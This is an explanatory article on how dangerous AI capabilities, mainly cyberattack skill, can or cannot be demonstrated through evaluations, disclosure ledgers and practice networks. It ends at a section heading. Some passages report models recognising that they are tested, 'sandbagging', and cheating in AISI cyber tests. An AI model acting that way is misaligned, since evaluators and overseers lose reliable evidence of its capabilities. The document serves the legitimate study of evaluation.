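# Why some dangerous AI capabilities can be proven by demonstration and others cannot

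## What makes a demonstration of a dangerous capability convincing and safe

A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do, or help a person do, that could cause severe harm. AI companies and government institutes test models for such capabilities. Much of the concern is about four: attacking computer systems, helping to make biological weapons, persuading people on a large scale, and autonomous replication, in which a model obtains computing resources, copies itself to them and keeps itself running without human help. The public evidence for these four is very uneven, partly because of the models themselves and partly because of limits on what anyone can safely show. Only some dangerous tasks allow a demonstration, meaning a test or public result in which the model performs the task, or one close to it, and others can judge the outcome.

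Software is the easy case. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model found flaws including a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. This was a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw that the software's maintainers don't know about and so haven't fixed. OpenBSD's maintainers have since patched it. Nobody has to take Anthropic's word that the flaw was real, because anyone can read the faulty code and the repair.

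A direct test of whether a model would help an amateur make a biological weapon would require someone to try to build one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, acknowledges that evaluators cannot watch for that outcome and proposes testing instead whether the model helps someone pass a multiple-choice exam on the subject. In 2025, Anthropic put stricter safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because the company could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help an amateur in this way. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, reviewed the published tests of eight AI companies. They concluded that the tests gave no strong evidence that models can enable an amateur to make a biological weapon, but that Anthropic was largely right to add the safeguards.

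### Capability, willingness and risk

Harding and Sharadin's *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024) proposes that a model has a capability exactly when it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried". *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) takes up this account and separates competence (having the capability) from performance (showing it), which is all that tests record.

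A model can perform below its competence because it refuses a task, or because it is too cautious or too reckless to finish it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured traits such as risk aversion and found that systems with similar capabilities got predictably different results when their traits differed. Researchers call these traits propensities, which *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes as what a system tends to do, as distinct from what it can do.

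*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) argues that discussions of dangerous capabilities conflate the ability to cause harm with the tendency to do so. Most people have skills they could use to do serious damage, but social norms and incentives keep most of them from doing it. The paper therefore recommends that evaluators look for the circumstances that lead to dangerous behaviour. This seems right for a model acting by itself, but the argument is weaker for misuse, where a person supplies the intent and the model only has to comply.

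Risk depends on much more than the model. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes it as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for a particular actor. The ladder is whatever that actor already has (expertise, money, materials, access), and a model can add rungs to it. A propagandist with a fluent model may still have no audience, and someone with a good explanation of uranium enrichment still has no centrifuges. So the same model can make very little difference to a novice and a large difference to a state programme with one rung missing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also points out that a system assessed under restricted access may pose different risks once somebody connects it to stronger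 tools or offers it to other users.

A demonstration bears on capability. A company that has proved a capability still needs separate evidence about willingness and about risk.

### Uplift and proxy tasks

Developers run structured tests, called evaluations, largely to learn whether a model is approaching a capability threshold, the level at which a company's safety framework or a law requires stronger safeguards. Some evaluations are quizzes. In others, the model works through a task with software tools, or people attempt something difficult with the model's help.

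That last design measures uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as the internet. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as a ratio:

U = (performance of people with the model) ÷ (performance of people without it)

The ratio of people's scores with the model to their scores without it is 1 if the model added nothing and 5 if people did five times as well with it. Vaccaro and colleagues want at least three groups in every study: people with ordinary tools, the model by itself, and people with the model. The model-only group shows whether the participants contributed anything or just passed on the model's answer. If unaided people score zero and people with the model score above zero, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as an alarm because the model has made possible something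 that was impossible before. The ratio also has a ceiling when unaided people already do well. If they score 25%, a fivefold gain would require a score of 125%, a problem that Ho and Berg raised about one of Anthropic's published thresholds.

Nobody can ethically measure uplift on the harmful task itself. Researchers therefore use a safer proxy task and infer the dangerous capability from the result. The inference gap is the reasoning needed to get from that result to the claim that the model could cause the harm. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) divides the concern into whether the test measured the capability and whether the capability carries over to the setting that matters. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models sometimes score well on standard tests because they have memorised the answers, and laboratory testing often overstates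 how useful a system is in real settings.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest narrowing the gap by measurement. Researchers would score tasks for similarity along several dimensions, then check that results on the proxy predict results on similar tasks before extending the conclusion to less similar ones. They give an out-of-sample R² above 0.25 as an example threshold. This is modest, since it means the proxy accounts for just over a quarter or more of the variation in the other task's results. A more serious limit is that researchers can run the check only between tasks that are safe enough to run, so the final step to the harmful task remains an extrapolation.

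### Information hazards

Even a test that hurts nobody can produce dangerous knowledge. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) called this problem an information hazard, meaning a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He sorted these hazards by what gets passed on. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, from which a capable developer can work out the details. An attention hazard can arise when someone points out which already published facts matter. An adversary has countless ways of doing harm to search through, and publicly discussing the most worrying one shortens the search.

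Bostrom also observed that merely showing something is possible, such as a nuclear bomb, can make others more likely to try to repeat it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to prove a dangerous capability responsibly, because a developer who removes every technical detail from an announcement still reveals that the capability exists. Silence does not fully solve the problem either, since an adversary who notices an attempt at concealment may conclude that the secret is valuable.

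Bostrom's paper lists these harms but doesn't estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so it can't settle how much a company should withhold. Companies can also use secrecy as an excuse for reporting too little. Ho and Berg accept that some omissions from companies' biological test reports protect the public, but many of the missing details look harmless to publish, such as the range of possible scores or how hard the testers tried to get the model to succeed.

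### Four conditions

The following four conditions are this reference's own way of comparing the cases, not an established standard. A demonstration is convincing and safe to the extent that:

1. outsiders can check the result;
2. testers can perform the act without a victim;
3. the developer can publish the evidence, or the evidence becomes harmless with time;
4. the tested task is close to the harmful one.

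Outside checking matters because developers mostly evaluate their own models. Ho and Berg found that most company tests of biological risk were described in so little detail that readers largely have to trust the results. They also noted that companies have a reason to test lightly, since a worrying score means extra safety work.

Whether testers can demonstrate a dangerous capability without a victim depends on whether they can copy the target. A researcher can attack a program on an isolated machine, and it is the same program that runs everywhere else, but nobody can copy an electorate to test on. In most fields, therefore, the closer a test is to the harmful act, the harder it is to avoid harming someone. Software is unusual in avoiding much of this problem, though not all of it. Finding a flaw is only one part of attacking a defended organisation, and CSIS warns that safe tests cannot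 perfectly reproduce classified networks, advanced laboratories or real crises.

Delaying publication can make evidence of a software flaw safer to release. Under coordinated disclosure, security researchers report a flaw privately to the maintainer and publish details only after a fix or a deadline. Once users have installed the fix, the details are of little use to an attacker. No maintainer can issue a patch for a pathogen, so a recipe that is too dangerous to publish this year may be just as dangerous in ten years.

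### Ruling in and ruling out

Ruling in a dangerous capability means showing that a model has it, and ruling one out means showing that the model lacks it. Ruling in is much easier when the test is the real task. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that a single success proves the model can do at least that much. They also caution that a test score may not predict how well a model would do on other kinds of tasks. A model that answers 60% of a set of security questions will probably do about as well on more questions from the same set, but it may do better or worse on the tasks attackers choose, which aren't drawn from that set.

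A failed demonstration is harder to interpret than a successful one, because a low score may reflect the test set-up rather than the limit of the model's ability. Barnett and Thiergart give an example from security testing. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaw in one benchmark. Another team then gave the same model better scaffolding, which is the surrounding software that supplies a model with tools and lets it work in steps. It exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when it could try repeatedly.

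A demonstration can also fail because of how the model behaves. Some models now recognise that they are being tested and behave differently, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities. A model might "sandbag", or underperform on purpose. The statement concludes that tests cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability, and that the worst behaviour testers find is normally only a lower bound on the worst the model could do.

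Barnett and Thiergart allow one exception, for misuse by people. In that case, evaluators need to draw out more of a model's abilities than attackers could, not everything it could ever do. They can start with an advantage, such as access to a version of the model without safety training, but that advantage nearly disappears if the developer publishes the model or a thief copies it. The comparison with attackers doesn't help when a model acts on its own, because the model might use abilities that no evaluator managed to draw out.

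A trial that finds "no significant difference" between people with and without a model doesn't establish that the model is safe, because the trial may have been too small to detect a difference. Vaccaro and colleagues would accept a claim of safety only when the data place the effect within limits that the researchers set beforehand. They also want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect worth worrying about, because they consider missing a real danger worse than raising a false alarm.

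With proxy tasks, failure is often more informative than success. A biology quiz tests knowledge that a weapon-maker would need, but not the other requirements. Ho and Berg therefore treat a low score as a good sign that a model adds little risk, but call a high score "highly ambiguous". *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* later found a gap between computer benchmarks and usefulness in a real laboratory. The ambiguity of a high score doesn't contradict Barnett and Thiergart, because success at the whole task would still prove the capability. A low score is reassuring only if the testers gave the model a fair chance to do well.

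Political scientists call a test a smoking-gun test when a positive result strongly supports a hypothesis but a negative one barely weakens it, as Bennett explains in *Process Tracing with Bayes* (2014). In a hoop test, failing seriously weakens the hypothesis, but passing adds little support. The repaired OpenBSD flaw is smoking-gun evidence that the model can find serious flaws. A biology quiz is closer to a hoop test. A capable enough model passes every such test available, which leaves its developer without reassurance that the model is safe or proof that it is dangerous.

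### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule puts sizes on this:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior and posterior odds are the odds we give that the model is dangerous before and after the test. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by the probability of the same result if the model is harmless. The figures below are invented.

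Suppose an evaluator initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. Dangerous models pass a quiz 90% of the time, and harmless ones pass it 60% of the time.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Posterior odds | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model passes the quiz | 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5 | 0.375 | about 27% |
| The model fails the quiz | 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25 | 0.0625 | about 6% |
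| A result 100 times likelier from a dangerous model | 100 | 25 | about 96% |

The quiz is a hoop test. Passing it raises the estimated probability that the model is dangerous by seven points, and failing it removes most of that probability. But if some dangerous models sandbag, so that only 60% of them pass, both likelihood ratios become 1 and the estimate stays at 20% whatever the model scores.

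In practice, people disagree about the ratio, meaning how much more likely a capable model is to pass the test than an incapable one. For reports of software flaws, somebody can count the false alarms. For biological weapons, nobody has one set of models known to be capable of helping and another known not to be, so nobody can measure how often each kind passes a quiz. An expert who thinks the quiz is close to the real work will assign a high ratio, a sceptic will assign one near 1, and they can't settle the disagreement from the test result.

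Bennett notes that strong evidence can bring together observers who started far apart. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of danger at 5%, a worried colleague puts it at 60%, and both accept the ratios in the table. If the model passes the quiz, their estimates rise to about 7% and 69%, slightly further apart than before. The result with a ratio of 100 would instead raise them to about 84% and 99%. A regulator who needs both of them to accept a costly rule will get much further with that result than by arguing about the quiz.

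## Cyber: software flaws that outsiders can check

Most of the evidence strong enough to sway both a sceptic and a worried colleague comes from software security. A security flaw is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use. When a model reports one, someone else can check the report by running the program and triggering the mistake.

### From a crash to a public record

Carlini and colleagues describe how they searched for flaws with Claude Mythos Preview. They put a program and its source code in a container, a sealed-off software environment with no internet connection, and gave the model a short instruction that amounted to "find a security flaw in this program". The model read the code, guessed where flaws might be and ran the program to test its guesses. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw, with steps to reproduce it. The researchers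 ran many copies at once and gave each a different file to avoid getting the same flaw hundreds of times.

Most of the flaws the team describes involve memory: a program reads or writes data where it shouldn't. A standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects this as the program runs and reports an error, so nobody has to judge whether the model's explanation is plausible. When the team sent the makers of the Firefox browser 112 flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, all 112 were real.

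The tool can miss a flaw that lets a stranger log in as an administrator, because the program may run without any error. A person then has to decide that the behaviour is wrong. A confirmed crash is also weak evidence of how serious a flaw is. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for handling video, but Carlini and colleagues thought an attacker would struggle to do much with it.

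Six outside security firms therefore reproduce the findings, judge whether they are real and how serious they are, and write reports for the maintainers, according to a public dashboard last updated on 2 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Coordinated disclosure then begins, and Anthropic's outer limit for publishing the details is 90 days plus another 45. Once a fix is out, the flaw often gets a number in CVE, an industry-wide public catalogue of known software flaws. By November, the CVE entries from Anthropic's programme included flaws in the Linux kernel, the database PostgreSQL, the office suite LibreOffice and the encryption library OpenSSL.

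The maintainer's check is probably the most useful of these. Anthropic hires the security firms, but a maintainer has no stake in the model's reputation and loses time on every false alarm.

Unknown flaws also avoid the problem of memorised answers, because the training data can't contain a description of a flaw that nobody has described. Tests built from old flaws do have this problem. When Carlini and colleagues asked Mythos Preview to exploit a set of known Linux flaws, it sometimes referred to other people's published walkthroughs. A model may still rely on patterns it learned from similar mistakes to find an unknown flaw, but human experts do that too. The argument only covers flaws that were unknown, and Anthropic's count of valid findings includes some that other people had already reported.

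A repair proves that a flaw existed, but it doesn't show whether a model found it or how much help the model had. Carlini and colleagues report that the model found almost all of the flaws with no human help after the first instruction, and that the search that turned up the OpenBSD flaw took a thousand runs and cost under $20,000. Readers without access to the model can check the flaw but have to trust the company on the rest. A few outsiders did have access, including the UK AI Security Institute, whose *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up over its predecessors.

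### The results of April 2026

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, so that they could start repairing important software. The company was most worried about the model's skill at writing exploits, according to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). An exploit is a working attack that uses a flaw to make a program do something its owner never allowed, and many flaws never lead to one.

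The best-known figure comes from Firefox, where Opus 4.6 had found a set of flaws in the part of the browser that runs code from web pages. Anthropic's researchers asked the model to turn those flaws into exploits, and it succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. They repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which succeeded 181 times and partly succeeded in 29 more attempts.

The figure counts 181 successful attempts on one set of flaws, not 181 different ways of breaking into a browser. Firefox's developers had fixed all of these flaws in the next version. The target was a test program that imitated part of Firefox without its sandbox, the barrier that confines the damage when something goes wrong. The task was therefore a proxy for attacking the real browser, though quite a close one. I would put more weight on the comparison between the models, since both faced the same flaws under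 the same conditions.

The more alarming claim has less public evidence. Carlini and colleagues report that the model once combined four flaws into a single browser attack that did escape the sandboxes, but they withheld the details because the flaws were still unpatched. In April, over 99% of the flaws the model had found were unpatched, so Anthropic could describe fewer than 1% of them.

For the rest, the company offered a check on severity. Professional reviewers rated 198 of the model's reports, matching its severity rating in 89% of them and coming within one level in 98%. Carlini and colleagues calculated that if this pattern held, Anthropic had over a thousand more critical flaws waiting. It may not hold, because the team sent its most severe findings for review first, and the reviewers might have agreed less often about the others.

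Epoch AI, a research group, later tested the wider claim by gathering about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits. This supports the claim without relying on Anthropic's choice of examples, though it is still unclear how well benchmark scores carry over to real attacks.

### How a hash commitment works

Anthropic also wanted to show that it really had the flaws it couldn't describe. It used hash commitments, which work like this:

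1. The company writes a document about the flaw, including the name of the software, the location of the mistake and the steps for reproducing it.
2. It runs the document through a hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. The current ledger uses a function called SHA-3-512, which always produces 512 bits.
3. It publishes the string and keeps the document secret.
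4. When the disclosure period ends, it publishes the document.
5. Anyone can run the document through the same function and compare the result with the original string.

Changing a single comma in the document would produce a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the document from the string, so the flaw stays secret. Nor does anyone know a practical way to write two documents that produce the same string, so the company can't swap in a better document later.

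A match shows that the document already existed in its current form when the company published the hash, but not that the flaw is real, that it is serious or that a model found it. Carlini and colleagues concede that, judging by the hashes alone, the files "could be empty". The commitment becomes useful only once the company releases the document and other people can test what it describes.

Anthropic takes the "date committed" in its ledger from its own records, and warns that this date can be earlier than the day it computed or first listed the hash. A reader who wants independent proof of timing needs a copy of the page that someone else saved at the time.

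A company could also abuse hash commitments by committing to a thousand guesses and revealing only those that turned out to be right. Keeping every hash on display guards against this. In *About this dashboard* (2026), Anthropic promises never to remove a hash, and it marks entries that it withdraws or finds to be duplicates. The ledger had 7,349 entries on 2 November. Outsiders can count the entries that Anthropic withdrew before revealing their contents, but they can't read them.

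A zero-knowledge proof can do more, because it lets anyone check mathematically that a secret has some stated property without learning the secret. In spring 2026 Google's Quantum AI group published one to show, without revealing the design, that it had a very efficient design for breaking a common type of encryption key on a future quantum computer. Trail of Bits' *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how, two weeks later, the security company exploited serious errors in Google's proof software to produce a proof of an even better design without any breakthrough in quantum computing. Google fixed the software, and its scientific claims survived, but anyone relying on such a proof still has to trust the code that checks it.

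### The "highlight reel" objection

Ten days after Anthropic's announcement, the security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie complained in their Schneier on Security essay *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen only a "highlight reel". They thought the company was trying to act responsibly, but objected that nobody outside it could tell whether the published successes were typical.

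They wanted to know how often the model raised false alarms, which agreement about severity doesn't measure. Other researchers had found that models which catch nearly every real flaw also report convincing flaws in code that has none. If a model produces ten false alarms for every real flaw, skilled people still have to do much of the work.

Anthropic has since published far more. These are the dashboard's totals for 2 November 2026, with the percentages worked out from them:

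| Stage | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reported by the models | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

The confirmation rate addresses part of the objection. The firms rejected only 367 of the 6,376 findings, which is hard to explain as a few lucky hits.

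But Schneier and Lie asked about the model's unfiltered output, and the firms have reviewed only about a sixth of it. Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity findings for review, so the reviewed group isn't a random sample. The share of all candidates that are real could be anywhere from about 16%, if all 31,590 unreviewed candidates are false, to about 99%, if they are all real. The true figure is presumably well inside that range, but it can't be worked out from the published totals. Having the same firms check a random sample of a few hundred unreviewed candidates would remove most of the uncertainty.

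The totals also cover several Claude models, so not all of the findings can be credited to Mythos Preview. Of the 5,087 reports, 3,225 (63%) went straight to maintainers without a check by an outside firm, in some cases because the maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. In April, Carlini and colleagues had said that humans validated every report before it went out, but warned that they might eventually have to relax this.

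Anthropic also lowered three of its totals in November, after finding that many of its reports duplicated one another. Publishing the correction counts slightly in the company's favour, but the October figures were too high and no outsider could have noticed.

The strongest evidence is at the bottom of the table. Maintainers have fixed 629 flaws, and anyone who knows the software can inspect the public fixes. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable measure than the number of confirmed findings. Outside bodies and maintainers have also issued 733 identifiers (230 CVE records and 503 advisories on the code-hosting site GitHub), although one flaw can have both and some flaws with identifiers have no fix yet. Readers no longer need to rely much on trust in Anthropic to accept the narrow claim that Claude models can find hundreds of real, previously unknown flaws in important software.

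Schneier and Lie noted that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of the published examples with smaller, cheaper models that anyone can use. Aisle had an advantage, because it already knew that there was something to find. Its result still weakens the case that only Mythos Preview could have found the flaws, but not the case that AI can find them. If other models can find them too, that is if anything more worrying, because restricting one model would achieve less.

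Their essay also discusses software unlike anything in the public record, such as code in medical devices and industrial control systems. The model working alone may do worse on such software, but an attacker who knows the field could compensate for that. Hundreds of patches to popular open-source projects provide little evidence about either possibility.

### What slow repair does to the safety of disclosure

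The argument that software flaws are safe to use in demonstrations depends on users installing fixes before the details become public. At the beginning of November, however, maintainers had not yet fixed 4,458 of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

In April, Anthropic said that under 1% of its findings had been patched. The November figure is 1.7% as a share of all candidates, which is closer to what Anthropic measured in April. The 12% figure has a different denominator, so comparing it with April's figure would exaggerate the improvement.

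Some of this is just delay. Many reports are recent, and patches take time to write and test. Maintainers of open-source software are also receiving more reports than before, and Anthropic says it considers their workload when deciding whom to contact. The models have made flaws much easier to find, but the human work that follows has not become much easier. Anthropic describes human review as the step that limits how much it can disclose.

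A disclosure deadline can pass before maintainers fix the flaw. Security researchers set deadlines to stop maintainers from ignoring reports, and a deadline works only if the researchers are willing to enforce it. They can chase the maintainer or grant more time when there are only a few flaws, but with thousands, somebody will more often have to choose between publishing details of an unfixed flaw and not enforcing the deadline.

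Releasing a fix also carries some risk, because it shows everyone which code changed. An attacker can work out from the change what was wrong and attack people who haven't updated. This used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks for each flaw. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview could do it without help, starting from a public identifier and the published code change. One such exploit, for Linux, took under a day and cost less than $2,000. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched once maintainers have released a fix, but many users may not have installed it.

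Disclosing a flaw is safe once maintainers have fixed it and users have installed the fix, but the same kind of model that proves the capability makes the period before that more dangerous. The flaws are still worth finding and fixing, because they existed before the model found them and somebody else could find them too. But a developer can safely show the public its results only as fast as maintainers and users can keep up with the repairs, which for now means a small fraction of them.

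Publishing totals and hashes solves part of the problem. The ledger leaves out project names and types of flaw until a disclosure period ends, so it contains almost nothing an attacker could use, but until then sceptics also have almost no way to test its claims.

### When there is no patch: weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them, is a harder case because correcting a line of code can't fix weak mathematics. Everyone who uses a weak scheme has to move to another one. Three sets of results from 2026 show how much the consequences of a weakness depend on whether anyone still relies on the scheme.

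In July, Anthropic announced that one of its researchers, working with Mythos Preview, had found a much faster attack on HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that the US standards agency NIST was considering as a future standard. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that recovering a secret key for the smallest test version would once have taken about 2^64 operations and now takes about 2^38, roughly 67 million times fewer. Because HAWK was only a candidate, Anthropic could publish the full technical details and code that runs the attack. HAWK's designers had every reason to defend it, but they confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme, which makes this an unusually clear demonstration of a dangerous capability.

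Google DeepMind's November results concern RSA, a widely used method whose security depends on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors. Kovacs (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that the company's AI agents worked with cryptographers to find two ways of making attacks on old 1024-bit keys cheaper. Keys of 2048 bits and longer remain secure.

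Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports that in the first piece of work, two agents repeated an earlier laboratory attack that forges a digital signature. They wrote about 33,500 lines of code, ran 336 experiments and fixed their own errors. The forgery would have taken a single processor core 391 years, compared with 1,380 years for the earlier attack, but the agents finished it in under four days by using up to 300,000 cores. Most of the gain came from better code and organisation, and the agents found no new way of breaking RSA. The underlying method dates from 2007, according to a post in Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "RSA"*, and doesn't work against signatures as people normally use them.

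This result is a demonstration, but under conditions that favored the attacker. The attacker has to get a signing service to sign about four billion chosen inputs, and DeepMind's team used a software stand-in for the signing device, whereas the earlier team attacked real hardware. The second piece of work is a design, not a demonstration. It describes a way to factor 1024-bit keys in bulk, which would reduce the work needed for each additional key by a factor of about 30. That figure comes from a mathematical model. Mathematicians can check the reasoning, but nobody has implemented the algorithm yet, so there is no result to inspect.

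DeepMind could publish papers on both because most of the slow work of replacement was already done. NIST stopped allowing new signatures with 1024-bit keys long ago. For an ordinary software flaw, replacement comes after the discovery.

The third case is harder for outsiders to check. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, while testing unreleased models. They say there is no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's newer standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. They have told the US government about the weaknesses but haven't named the affected schemes, and they are not publishing their methods or the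 exact dates of the discoveries.

Withholding the methods seems right, given how long the replacement will take. But it leaves the public where it was with Mythos Preview in April, or somewhat worse off, because it can't expect a stream of repaired flaws this time. For now, the evidence is the word of two competing companies and of a government that has referred to the discoveries and urged everyone to switch faster. Their statements count for something, particularly as the companies say they made the discoveries separately. Secrecy didn't prevent speculation. A week earlier, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries* (Otto, 2026) reported that researchers had set up a group to assess such advances. At that point there were rumours but no public evidence of a practical break.

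The companies may be able to offer proof instead of asking for trust, since some mathematical problems are very hard to solve but easy to check. When a man named Lu factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number that had been a public challenge for decades, Scientific American could report the success without establishing whether he had used AI, because anyone can multiply the factors and check the result. If the new weaknesses are strong enough to use in practice, a developer could solve a similar public challenge and keep the method secret. But, as Bostrom described, every adversary would then learn which scheme to work on while most of the internet was still using it.

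## Cyber: attacks on practice networks, and tests that reached real systems

An attacker who has found one flaw still has to move from machine to machine, collect passwords and reach something worth stealing. Finding hundreds of flaws that were later patched doesn't prove that a model can do all this. Testers use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks built for practising or testing attacks. The model has to carry out a whole intrusion, and testers can see whether it took control of the network. They own every machine, so a successful attack shouldn't harm anyone.

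In simpler tests, called capture-the-flag challenges, a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. In April 2026, Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. No model could complete these before April 2025. But even these expert-level challenges test skills one at a time, while a real attack chains together dozens of steps over hours, days or weeks.

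### From a weak network to a hardened one

AISI's range The Last Ones imitates a small, weakly defended company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which the institute estimates would take people 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Because ranges count steps, testers can see how far a failed attack got.

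Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The institute also limited how much text the model could process in each attempt. The model was still making progress when it reached that limit, so a higher limit would probably have raised its score.

Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which tests attacks on industrial equipment. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial systems. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reported that a newer version of the model finished both ranges a month later.

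The designers of The Last Ones planted a route for the attacker to find. On 1 December 2026 the institute published results from a harder range, Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no planted route. To win, a model has to find a weakness the builders didn't know they had left. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the range as a company network whose design had been through a security review.

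| Published | Model | Range | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

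All three models in the Zero Energy test are OpenAI's. An unrelated fault prevented a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The institute had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer", as quoted in Shanklin's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026).

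Twelve wins out of twelve is much stronger evidence than three out of ten. A model that won only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of winning all twelve. But repeated runs on one network only show how consistently the model wins there, and they can't show how many other networks it could take over.

### Which caveats matter

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution: no security team was watching, a setup error gave the model a head start, and the testers had switched off the filters that normally block requests for help with cyberattacks.

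The lack of a security team probably helped the model most, because a real intruder who sets off an alarm can lose access before getting anywhere. Irregular, a company that builds security tests for AI developers, also tested GPT-6 Astra, and the scores in its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* suggest that this matters. On short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, Astra averaged 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 85%. On evasion, the skill of avoiding detection, they scored 52% and 51%. The newer model was clearly better at breaking in but hardly better at staying hidden, and Zero Energy tested only breaking in.

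Irregular also found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which is hard to reconcile with its eleven successes in eleven attempts on a hardened network. The two testers may mean different things by "hardened". Until someone tests the model on a practice network with people defending it, the cautious conclusion is that it can take over a well-built network that nobody is defending.

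The models began with more access than the designers intended, so their successes don't prove that they could have succeeded from the intended starting point. But GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and never succeeded, so the error can't explain the difference between the models. Repeating the runs from the correct start would show whether the models needed the extra access, and the model's time would cost relatively little, at $168 a run.

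Switching off the safeguards was the right choice for measuring capability, because it doesn't make a network any easier to break into. It limits only what the result implies about customers using the public version, which has safeguards. Those safeguards may not offer protection for long. In 2026 AISI found that leading open-weight models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. Anyone can download an open-weight model's files and try to strip out its safeguards.

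Some features of a practice network make attacks harder for the model. For example, the network has no real employees to trick, and tricking employees is one of the most common ways into a real company.

A model might also reach the end state by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. A clear end state is good evidence only if somebody also checks how the model got there. How it got there matters less for Zero Energy, which had no official route, than for a range with a planted path.

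Even so, the result comes close to proving a capability that OpenAI had named in advance. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity if it can, among other things, plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Before Astra's release, OpenAI said that it could not rule this out. AISI considers its result support for the Critical rating, though the absence of defenders leaves some room for doubt. Without waiting for a test with defenders, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*).

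### Tests that reached real organisations

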